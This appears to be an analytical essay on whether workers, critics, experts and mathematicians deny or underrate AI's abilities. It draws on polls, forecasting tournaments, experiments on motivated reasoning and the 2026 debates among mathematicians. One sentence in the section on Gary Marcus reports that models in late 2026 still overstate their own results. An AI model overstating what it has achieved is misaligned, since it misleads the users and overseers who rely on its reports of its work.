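People may have a salary and a reputation at stake at work, whereas in a forecasting experiment they usually have a few dollars. So if self-interest leads people to deny AI's abilities, we would expect to see denial among workers whose jobs AI might do. Loyalty to a political party or a circle of fellow critics could also make someone unwilling to believe reports of AI's successes.

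### Other people's jobs

Most Americans expect AI to cut jobs, but most workers aren't worried about their own. Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* found this in March 2023, as did Quinnipiac University in April 2025 and March 2026, and the Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025.

| Date | Jobs in general | The worker's own job |
|---|---|---|
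| March 2023 | 55% thought businesses would use AI to replace people | 75% did not expect AI to do their job within ten years |
| April 2025 | 56% expected fewer job opportunities | 21% worried that AI might make their job obsolete |
| December 2025 | 60% expected layoffs or fewer workers in their industry | 10% worried about losing their job to AI |
| March 2026 | 70% expected fewer job opportunities | 30% worried that AI might make their job obsolete |

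Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac University, said in 2026 that people seemed more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. Both predictions can be correct, so the difference doesn't necessarily reflect self-protection. If every worker predicts that AI will reduce the number of jobs but spare their own, and AI then eliminates one job in ten, all of them will have been right about the number of jobs and nine in ten will also have been right about their own.

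Employers can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. That would hurt people looking for their first job more than those already in work, which may be why 81% of the youngest adults in the 2026 poll expected fewer opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. In Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago*, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A 55-year-old could agree and still expect to retire before those jobs are lost.

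To detect a bias, we need to compare workers' average estimate of their risk of losing their job with the share who actually lose it. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Yet the researchers found no statistically significant change in layoffs or job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI. The two years aren't up for the workers surveyed most recently, but so far the average worker looks too pessimistic. However, 53% of those who didn't use AI at work put their risk below 5%, and some of them may turn out to have been too confident.

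Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reported a poll of 1,250 employed adults in which about 3% had lost a job to AI and 6% had taken a job that AI created. The poll missed anyone who had lost a job and not found another, so the true share who lost jobs to AI is probably higher.

Some workers do fear losing their jobs to technology. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reported a poll in which 49% of people earning under $50,000 a year thought they could lose their job to AI. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% feared technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

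### Whether AI could do the job

Someone can fear losing their job to AI without thinking that AI does it well. Jennifer Schalhoub, a freelance writer in New Jersey, recently lost work writing letters to government officials and suspects that AI was partly responsible. She said that AI is taking over because people care less about the quality of the work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). She may well be right, since a client might accept worse letters if they cost almost nothing. But her explanation is also comforting for a writer who suspects she lost work to AI, and we can't tell from her remark alone whether its plausibility or its comfort weighed more with her.

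In June 2026, YouGov asked American workers whether AI could do their job as well as they can, and whether it could do most other people's jobs as well.

| Whose job | Definitely not | Probably not | Probably | Definitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 49% | 21% | 15% | 8% |
| Most other people's | 23% | 33% | 20% | 9% |

The difference between 49% and 23% is weaker evidence of self-protection than it looks. If we combine the two "yes" answers, 23% thought AI could do their own job and 29% thought it could do most other people's, a gap of only six points. The two sets of answers differ mainly in how sure people were, as we would expect if they simply know more about their own work. A bookkeeper knows which client brings in receipts in a shoebox and which one lies about mileage, but has only a vague idea of what a vet does.

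People who know a job well can also misjudge whether AI can do it. They think first of the awkward parts, which may take up little of the week. The bookkeeper may know the job very well but be two years out of date on AI. Still, "AI can't do my job" is a claim about the whole job, and Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work suggest that it was often true in late 2026. A worker who accepts that AI can do most of their tasks, but not the rest, isn't denying its capabilities.

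### What workers conclude from using AI

Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, tried to find out whether motivated reasoning explains the gap between people's worry about workers in general and their worry about themselves. George Ford, of the Phoenix Center, a think tank in Washington, used a Pew survey from December 2022 and this model:

$$r^{p} = \theta\, r^{s} + \lambda h + \gamma\,(r^{s}\times h) + \text{other factors}$$

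Here r^p is 1 if a worker expects AI to have a major impact on them personally and 0 otherwise, r^s is 1 if they expect it to have a major impact on workers generally and 0 otherwise, and h is 1 for heavy users of AI. θ measures how far light users apply their general expectation to themselves, and γ is the extra amount for heavy users. Ford argued that if workers reason defensively, heavy users should reassure themselves with the failures they have seen, so γ should be negative. If using AI makes the threat vivid, γ should be positive. If people only tend to think themselves luckier than others, γ should be zero.

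Ford estimated that expecting a major impact on workers in general made light users about 40 percentage points more likely to expect one on themselves, and heavy users about 50 points more likely. He concluded that the gap comes from inexperience rather than denial.

Denial could also produce a positive γ, which weakens the test. A worker who dreads AI may avoid it, and will then be among the light users who say it won't affect them. And if Kunda is right that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, watching AI do the work every day should make denial harder. Pew also ran the survey about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so few of the heavy users can have had much experience with it. Workers who expected a "major impact" may also have welcomed it.

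Hartley and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer data. People who used AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it at 25%, compared with 18% for those who didn't, and an extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. People who feared losing their job more than most were more likely to use AI for programming or mathematics, while nearly half of the less fearful used it for writing. The researchers suggest that people learn what AI can replace by watching it do a central part of their job. These findings count against the idea that the most exposed workers deny the most, though fear of falling behind may also lead workers to practise with AI more.

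Workers who use AI more are not always more worried about their jobs. Boston Fed researchers estimated that workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive had a 6% chance of being worried about their job, about the same as those who strongly disagreed. The estimate was 21% for workers in the middle, who used AI without clear benefit.

### Being told how exposed a job is

Workers in denial about whether machines could do their jobs would be expected to resist correction. In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023), Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner tested how workers respond to correction. In spring 2022 they asked 3,012 German workers how far machines could take over their occupation. They then gave a random group an estimate from a federal research institute, based on experts' judgments of what share of each occupation's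 core tasks a computer or computer-controlled machine could perform without help.

On average, workers guessed too low, and those in the most automatable occupations were furthest off. The second finding is probably partly a statistical effect, because someone whose true figure is near the top of the scale has much more room to guess too low than too high.

The informed workers became more concerned about their future, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. In highly automatable occupations, they also put their chance of taking further training 4.6 percentage points higher than the uninformed workers' 38%. Workers in occupations that are hard to automate showed no such effect. So the workers most at risk had underestimated the danger, and they moved in the right direction when given a credible figure. Most of them seem to have been misinformed rather than unwilling to know. The effect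 on concern was small, though, and some people may have discounted the figure.

People also seem to reject predictions that they find too extreme. In a study described by ScienceBlog, people worried more about losing their job in the next decade when given a forecast of automation by 2060 than when given one for 2026. The researchers suspected that people found the 2026 forecast less believable, and people whose workplaces had not changed had some reason to doubt it. Defensiveness could also explain the result, since the 2026 forecast is more frightening.

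The threat to jobs can also change what people do without changing what they believe. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2,000 British and American managers watched a video on AI's productivity benefits, on its potential to displace workers, or on something unrelated. The displacement video reduced their intention to adopt AI and argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The threat of replacement gives managers a reason to keep AI out only if they believe that it works.

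The researchers showed these participants the information, so none of them could avoid it. Researchers could test for avoidance better by letting workers choose what to read. They might send workers links to two free reports, one on how well AI performs the tasks of their own occupation and one on an unrelated occupation. Busy people would open neither. Workers in threatened occupations who opened only the unrelated report would probably be avoiding bad news, unless they had already guessed what their own report contained.

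Outside experiments, people turn AI down for a mixture of reasons. *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), an article carried by Fortune (2026), profiled workers who resist it. One of them, Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, uses AI every week for mundane tasks but not for slides. She called herself "a little biased" because she had taken time to hone that skill, and she didn't say that AI makes bad slides. The article also reports that about a quarter of the workers who had AI tools available but didn't use them had tried AI at work and found it unhelpful.

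*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) found that, among workers who voiced concerns about using AI agents in their jobs, 45% doubted that the systems were accurate, capable or reliable, and 23% feared replacement. Some may have cited doubts about the systems because that sounds better than admitting a fear of replacement. However, workers favoured automating 46% of their current tasks, even after the researchers had asked them to consider job loss. For those tasks, wishful thinking would lead them to overrate AI.

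### Successes that nobody sees

Reif, Larrick and Soll reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that people judge colleagues who use AI to be less competent or less diligent. Even people who think highly of AI can make this judgment. The more capable a manager thinks AI is, the less the manager can infer about an employee from a good report written with its help.

Workers respond to the prospect of such judgements even when it harms their work. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to sort images into categories with the help of AI recommendations. They could win a longer contract if an evaluator from human resources gave good feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less and did worse. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that trying to reassure some workers by telling them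 the evaluator already knew about their strong record made no difference. Workers often explained that the praise had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants with a reason to care about their image followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, even though they knew it was right 85% of the time. The answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time, so each substitution lowered the chance of a correct answer by 60 points, and their overall accuracy fell by 2.7 points (4.5% of 60). They had not denied that the AI was good, but anyone who saw them choose to manage without it might have concluded that it wasn't much use.

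Others use AI and hide it. In YouGov's June 2026 poll, 9% of Americans said they had hidden how much they use AI from a partner or family member, as did 28% of those who use it several times a day. The poll doesn't show how many hide it from an employer. But 11% of Americans, and 21% of adults under 30, said they had submitted work that AI produced as their own, which means a person gets the credit when that work is good.

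Secrecy by itself doesn't make AI look worse, because people may hide its failures as well as its successes. What matters is which come to light more often. Let s be the share of AI-assisted work that is good, a the chance that others learn of AI's part in a good piece, and b the chance that they learn of it in a bad one. Then

$$\text{visible success rate}=\frac{s\,a}{s\,a+(1-s)\,b}$$

In a hypothetical example, 90 of 100 pieces of work done with AI are good, but colleagues learn of AI's part in only 18 of those and in 6 of the 10 bad ones. They see a success rate of 75% instead of 90%. Failures plausibly surface more often, because an invented citation reveals that AI was used, while a good letter looks like one a person wrote. The colleagues then underrate AI honestly, on the evidence they have, because other people hid their use of it to look competent.

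In some offices, employees may instead be biased toward overstating what AI can do. Hartley and colleagues note that firms increasingly consider employees' use of AI in annual performance reviews. An employee facing such a review has a reason to report each success with AI and leave out the time spent correcting its output.

### Two camps

In December 2024 Casey Newton, a journalist who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, divided AI's critics into two camps. One thinks "AI is real and dangerous", and the other thinks "AI is fake and it sucks". Newton belonged to the first camp and argued that people in the second were so focused on AI's current limits that they failed to appreciate how fast it was advancing. He also held Gary Marcus largely responsible for inspiring the second camp.

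Marcus replied that Newton had distorted his views, and the writers David Karpf and Edward Ongweso Jr. published rebuttals too. The most systematic reply was Benjamin Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024). Riley, who counts himself a sceptic, sorted sceptics into groups such as cognitive scientists, linguists, artists and teachers, and argued that "fake and it sucks" doesn't describe them. Many of the cognitive scientists thought artificial general intelligence was achievable, though not just by giving language models more data and computing power. Teachers worry that students will let AI think for them, and Riley pointed out that this would hardly be a problem if AI were fake.

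Riley was right that Newton's second label combines several opinions. "It sucks" can mean that AI does poor work or that it does harm, and the teachers mean harm. But some of the sceptics Riley described made claims about capability. The cognitive scientists held that language models were relatively limited at reasoning and at solving novel problems. That was defensible in 2024 but is out of date now that AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics. Newton was closer to the truth about the speed of progress. The scientists' narrower claim, that scaling alone would not be enough, may still be correct, since developers have also changed how they train models.

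Neither writer showed why people held the views they did. Members of a camp may agree out of loyalty or because they have read the same research. If Little and Nunnari are right that having to argue for a side biases people more than belonging to one does, the risk of bias is greatest for writers who have publicly taken a side, including both Newton and Marcus.

Some sceptics accuse the enthusiasts of denial. Dwayne Monroe's *The AGI Inquisition* (2026) calls artificial general intelligence a marketing term and describes its believers as dimly aware that the industry is running into physical limits but unable to accept it. Monroe adds that companies are surely orchestrating some of the online attacks on critics. He is entitled to ask companies to show their work, but he offers no evidence for the orchestration or for what he says believers secretly know.

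### Whether the left dismisses AI

By 2026 commentators were also arguing over whether the political left in particular dismisses AI. *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026), published in the left-leaning magazine The New Republic, covers research on AI at work by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Its summary says that reality doesn't match the industry's "puffery", then adds, "For now." Although this may sound dismissive of AI, it is a claim about workplaces and can be true of a very capable technology that employers have been slow to adopt.

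Democrats worry more about AI in polls by Quinnipiac University, and more about its effect on jobs in their households in polls by Reuters and Ipsos. We might expect left-leaning Americans to worry less if they thought AI was weak.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI (March 2026) | 49% | 28% |
| AI is developing faster than they expected (March 2026) | 58% | 51% |
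| AI will reduce job opportunities (April 2025) | 65% | 51% |
| Worried that AI might make their own job obsolete (workers, April 2025) | 31% | 16% |
| Worried about AI taking a job in their household (June 2026) | 61% | 47% |
| Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time (March 2026) | 20% | 19% |

Of the attitudes these polls measure, trust in AI is the closest to a belief about its capability, and the parties hardly differ on it. Reuters reported that "skepticism" about AI runs higher among Democrats, but its figures measured worry about jobs, and someone who worries about losing a job to AI usually thinks it can do at least some of the work. Left-wing writers or academics may still be dismissive of AI, since they are a small part of the Democratic electorate and the polls could miss their views.

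### When "it's marketing" is a good answer

Many people distrust AI companies. In a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, 78% thought AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, and the same share thought they were trying to give themselves more power. Neither belief implies that the products don't work, and 71% thought the companies were also trying to advance science and medicine.

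A company's interest in a claim is a good reason to doubt it when nobody else can check it. Monroe notes that after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia both declared that the age of artificial general intelligence had begun. Altman sells the model and Huang sells the chips that run such models. Since people disagree about what the term means, no test could show that they were wrong. Employers' claims deserve similar caution. Hartley and colleagues list Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and several other large firms that have cited AI as a reason for layoffs, yet they found no significant rise in layoffs in occupations exposed to AI. Some of those firms may have been right about their own staff, but attributing layoffs to AI also sounds better to shareholders than admitting to having hired too many people.

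An outside test removes much of the reason for doubt, particularly if the testers write new questions, keep them from the company and publish the failures too. Some doubt may remain if the company chose or paid the testers. A computer-checked proof leaves almost no doubt that the result is correct, but a sceptic who accepts it can still ask how many other problems the company tried without success, how much the attempt cost and how much people helped. For everyday work, people can also try a current model on a task whose answer they already know, without having to trust anybody.

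Distrust becomes unreasonable when no evidence could reduce it. In *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form of conspiracy theory*, published in The Skeptic, the management scholar Benjamin Dow accepts that it is reasonable to suspect AI companies of withholding information or serving themselves. He considers it unreasonable to reinterpret contrary evidence as further proof of a plot. Someone who dismisses a press release as marketing may have a point, but to dismiss an independent test the same way, they need some evidence that the testers are compromised.

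The same caution should apply to people who gain if AI is impressive. Investors want their shares to rise, and many employees of AI companies also own shares. Staff also have their pride at stake. An engineer who reads that a model they helped build has passed a difficult test is getting good news about their own performance, the kind of news Thaler's participants most readily believed.

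## Experts who underrate AI

Experts can underrate AI by forecasting too little progress or by denying something an AI system has already done. Wishful thinking can bias a forecast too, but a wrong forecast isn't denial, because no demonstration had contradicted it when the expert made it.

The mathematician Terence Tao has been both right and badly wrong about AI without denying its capabilities. In 2023 he predicted that AI could become a reliable coauthor in mathematical research by 2026, and The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that he was right. In autumn 2026 he estimated that people and AI would together settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the pattern of the prime numbers, in about 2050. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the proof came a month later. Levent Alpöge, a number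 theorist at Anthropic, had worked on it for about six weeks with the company's model, Claude, and members of the Lean community independently confirmed that the proof's code passed the computer's check.

### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with the 38 outcomes known so far. Three of the AI questions were about benchmark scores: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest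 for school pupils. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One such surprise wouldn't prove much, since an event with a probability of 8.6% should happen about one time in twelve. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't four independent mistakes, because all of them depended on how fast language models improved.

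The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

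The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and clean energy, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. Their higher AI forecasts don't fit well with wishful thinking, since people worried about threats to humanity might hope for slow AI and fast clean energy. A simpler explanation is that specialists expect a lot from their own field, and that nobody knew which field was about to advance quickly. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat an algorithm that just extended the existing trend.

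The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel called LEAP several times a year. In the early results, published in *Introducing LEAP*, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast they would come. The institute later revised the report because critics found a mistake in how it had framed a question that involved predicting other people's views. A reader who confuses experts' predictions of their colleagues' views with the experts' own opinions can easily misjudge how much experts expect of AI.

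LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts made in August and September 2025 by 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. They estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems, including Navier–Stokes, that each carry a million-dollar prize. Events soon overtook the question. Because substantial help counts as a success, how much OpenAI's agents did unaided hardly affects the scoring of these forecasts.

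The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave of its forecasting panel. Panelists revisited a question from the first wave, in summer 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. They also forecast METR's time horizon and the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Asking the same people again helps to distinguish caution from stubbornness. An economist who expected little effect in 2025 but raised the estimate after a year of surprises has responded to the evidence. One whose estimate never changes may have a good reason, but should be able to explain it.

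### Forecasts that were too high

The best-known overestimate of AI concerns radiologists. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, was referring only to reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

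Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes performing procedures, advising other doctors and deciding which scans a patient needs. But Hinton's advice in 2016 was about whether to train people for the job, so he narrowed his claim to reading images after events had gone against it. Sceptics who do this are accused of moving the goalposts, and the same standard should apply to him.

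Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, made a similar mistake about cars. In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Nathan Meikle (2018) recounts asking him when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell called himself more pessimistic than most experts and said probably not until 2025 or 2030. The first date has passed, and people still drive nearly all the miles. Meikle put the same question to 100 members of the public, whose median answer was 2055. He offered this as a sign that lay people underestimate technology, but so far their forecast looks more accurate than Russell's.

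### Misjudging exponential growth

People can underestimate progress without wanting it to be slow. One possible reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how much a quantity will grow when it is multiplied by the same factor in every period.

Suppose the longest task that AI can complete takes a person one hour in January and two hours in May. An observer who expects another hour every four months predicts seven hours by the January after next. If the length instead doubles every four months, the two years contain six doublings, and the correct prediction is

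$$1 \text{ hour} \times 2^{6} = 64 \text{ hours}$$

Both predictions fit the first two observations perfectly. Exponential growth also starts slowly, which makes doubters feel vindicated. Meikle gives the example of a disease that begins with one patient and doubles every day. After 27 days it has infected less than 1% of the world's population, and a week later it has infected everyone.

Meikle's doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah tested motivated reasoning and the tendency to underestimate exponential growth in six studies of ordinary Americans. In one, 455 people imagined putting a dollar in a bank and estimated its value after 20 and 40 years, without a calculator. At 10% interest, 61% guessed too low for 20 years and 79% for 40. When the money doubled every year, 92% guessed too low for 20 years, when the correct answer was just over $1 million. Participants had no reason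 to want an imaginary bank account to grow slowly, so motive can't explain these errors.

In September 2017, Meikle also asked 213 people when computers would be able to do various tasks, including some that, by his account, computers had already done.

| Task | Year computers did it | Median answer | Share who said "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
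| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

Most participants had probably not heard about the poker victory, which was only months old, and the question gave them no evidence to reject. Experts can also miss news from outside their field. Meikle quotes a 2013 book by two specialists in human judgement, which opens with the claim that recognising faces and catching a ball are far beyond the most powerful computers. By 2015, a computer had beaten people in an image-recognition contest.

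Three of the studies looked for motivated reasoning. In the first, 802 participants chose how intelligent computers were compared with either humans or chimpanzees, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle then showed them what their answers implied in 50 years. Someone who thought humans were a thousand times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improved by 50% a year, was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with such conclusions was 4.29 when the comparison was with humans and 4.54 when it was with chimpanzees. The gap was wider among those who had chosen the faster growth rates, whose averages were 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees.

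Pride in being human could explain this, but so could honest judgement. It is easier to believe that computers will far surpass a chimpanzee than that they will far surpass a person. Participants who noticed that their two answers implied something absurd may have rejected the less plausible conclusion more firmly.

In the next study, 639 people rated how much they agreed with statements about the future, including one that by 2060 computers would be capable of most tasks that humans can do today. Some participants read that this would free people to pursue their passions, some that it would cause mass unemployment, and some read only the prediction. Average agreement was 4.15 with the pleasant versions, 4.16 with the plain ones and 3.66 with the unpleasant ones. However, participants could have rejected the statement about unemployment without doubting that computers would become this capable,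 since governments might intervene or new jobs might appear.

The last study had the same weakness, because it compared computers that help workers with computers that replace them. It also found no sign that unpleasant consequences made people misjudge fast growth even more. Meikle's evidence for exponential growth bias is therefore much stronger than his evidence for motivated reasoning.

He compared 388 lay people's forecasts with those that AI experts had given in earlier surveys. The lay people expected faster progress than the experts did, though he had predicted the opposite. Their median date for a 50% chance that a machine could do most human jobs was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For a 50% chance that a computer would pass an hour-long Turing test, the median was 2030 for the lay people and 2040 for the experts.

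### Claims about what language models could not do

Some experts have named specific tasks that they said language models couldn't do, and such claims are easier to check than general forecasts. In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in *The New York Times* that these systems can't explain the rules of English syntax. For that reason, they argued, the systems "may well predict, incorrectly" that "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that John refuses to talk to people, rather than that nobody can reason with him. Readers soon tried the sentence on ChatGPT and reported that it gave the correct meaning.

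This was closer to denial than a bad forecast would have been, because the system already existed and Chomsky and his co-authors could have tested it in a minute. But they hedged by writing "may well". Chomsky also had a sincere theoretical reason to expect failure, since he had argued since the 1950s that statistics about word sequences can't account for grammar. Having argued this for so long, he also had a great deal to lose if the systems succeeded, and we can't tell from the article which mattered more. He had a severe stroke three months later, so we don't have a considered reply from him to the models that followed.

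In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, said on a podcast that even a future "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Everyone knows this, but he believed that no text explained it. ChatGPT, released that November, could say that the object would move.

LeCun kept his broader argument that language models lack a real grasp of the physical world, and he kept looking for an alternative. In late 2025 he left Meta to found a company that builds a different kind of AI. He now has a financial interest in the limits of language models, but he held the view long before he had the company, and may have founded it because of the view. His specific claim about tables was still wrong. The model had either learned the answer from text about tables or inferred it from other text.

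Gary Marcus has made more checkable claims than most critics, with mixed results. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published examples of absurd story continuations by GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model. In one, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, and GPT-3 has them drink it and die. The failures were real, but newer models soon handled many of the examples. Marcus replied that individual examples mattered less than the kind of error, and that companies could fix a well-known example by training on it. That is a fair objection to reusing old questions, but such training can't explain success on questions that nobody had published.

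In December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, he predicted that the model would still make things up and commit "shake-your-head stupid errors". He was right, and OpenAI acknowledged at the release that GPT-4 invented facts and made mistakes in reasoning. Models in late 2026 still overstate their own results.

Marcus made his boldest claims in May 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on what AI would be unable to do in 2029. His list included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The second prediction already looks doubtful. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026), the mathematician Matt Baker describes using AI to prove new theorems and formalise them, which means converting their proofs into this form. The prediction about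 cooking looks safer. By September 2026 Marcus was also passing on other people's warnings about AI, including one from Tao, in *Two dire warnings* (Marcus, 2026).

### What mathematicians said in 2026

Mathematicians are a good group to study for motivated denial because AI took over part of their work within months, they value thinking as highly as anyone, and a computer can check whether a proof is correct.

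On June 2, a group of 16 mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The press coverage collected by Universiteit Leiden (2026) includes the headline "Over 150 mathematicians warn governments not to believe the hype about AI". More than 2,600 people signed within weeks. The phrase about hype comes from a short passage for policymakers. In it, the drafters point out that technology companies gain by overstating what their products can do, and they advise governments to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

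This is source distrust, and it is reasonable. A minister who concluded from the headline that AI was bad at mathematics would have been wrong by September, but the drafters did not claim that. They dated their description of the technology to May 2026 and urged mathematicians to keep up with what the tools can do.

The drafters did make some claims about capability, writing that AI produces plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, and that the problem extends to computer-checked proofs. A proof checker confirms that the code proves the statement written in it, but a person still has to check that this statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language. An expert can resolve that specific doubt by reading the statement, without following the whole proof.

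The declaration also openly defends the profession's interests. Its drafters want credit to go only to humans, and they worry about hiring, funding and companies' influence over which problems people study. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) gives a co-author's view that industry publicity distorts the purpose of mathematics, which is to expand human understanding. A mathematician quoted by the University of Edinburgh avoids AI for a more personal reason, one that doesn't depend on how much AI knows. This person compares mathematical ideas to children and would not want AI to educate children.

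On September 11, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, published a second declaration, which appears in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They begin by admitting what a person in denial would avoid admitting, that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". They object that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new understanding, because whoever solved it had to find new ideas, which others then simplified and taught. If companies produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, the answers may come without the ideas.

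The medallists' emphasis on understanding reflects a standard mathematicians have held for decades, though critics could call it moving the goalposts because it comes just as machines start to win at solving problems. William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued in a well-known 1994 essay that mathematicians' real product is human understanding, not theorems. The medallists also explain why the old measure has stopped working, much as Deep Blue showed why chess had stopped being a good test of general intelligence.

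Mathematicians didn't always act on this standard, though. They have given some of their highest honours to people who solved famous problems. One of the signatories, Maryna Viazovska, won her Fields Medal largely for finding the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch, two scholars at MIT, describe an "ownership culture" built on who proved what first, and want the profession to abandon it. So mathematicians may have kept their stated values but changed how much weight they give them. Self-interest may have contributed, but mathematicians could make that change without misjudging what AI can do.

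Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that correct answers aren't enough even for people who only want to use mathematics, because without understanding they can't work out what they need to know. The Riemann proof should test this claim, since it runs to about 17 million lines of code and nobody understood how it worked when DeepTech reported on it. If engineers and scientists get everything they need from such proofs, Cohn will have been too pessimistic.

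More than 7,000 people signed the medallists' declaration within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the declaration's objections "will not age well". He argues that mathematicians have changed their idea of a proof before, and already accept human proofs too long for any one person to absorb. His employer gains if people agree with him, and the medallists gain if people go on valuing mathematicians. Both arguments are about what mathematics is for, and readers can judge them without deciding what motivates either side.

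Other mathematicians have been more openly sad than defensive. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who is spending time at Google DeepMind, suggested at the end of his prize lecture that AI will be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Plus Magazine's *ICM 2026 postcard Philadelphia* (2026) quotes him as saying that some version of mathematics will be lost and "it's ok to grieve that". Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians caught up in the Navier–Stokes dispute, had more reason than most to belittle OpenAI's result, but *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes him as calling it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the chess computer's famous defeat of the world champion.

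Students and junior researchers have the most to lose. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) describes a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions, which three doctoral students at MIT published on October 29. Asked whether their probability of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down "over the last couple of months", about 70% said down and 9% said up. 77% were less motivated to do research, and 10% were more motivated. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 people said they would be "very unhappy" and 6 said they would be "very happy".

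Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76% of respondents expected AI to make it harder to get a job with the possibility of tenure. Of those who described how they use AI, 54% had used it to prove particular results and 13% to generate complete proofs. People who thought AI was useless at mathematics would have little reason to answer this way. Some had stopped talking about unfinished work in case a colleague gave the problem to a model. In one account, a visitor heard about a problem a group was still working on and came back with an AI-generated proof.

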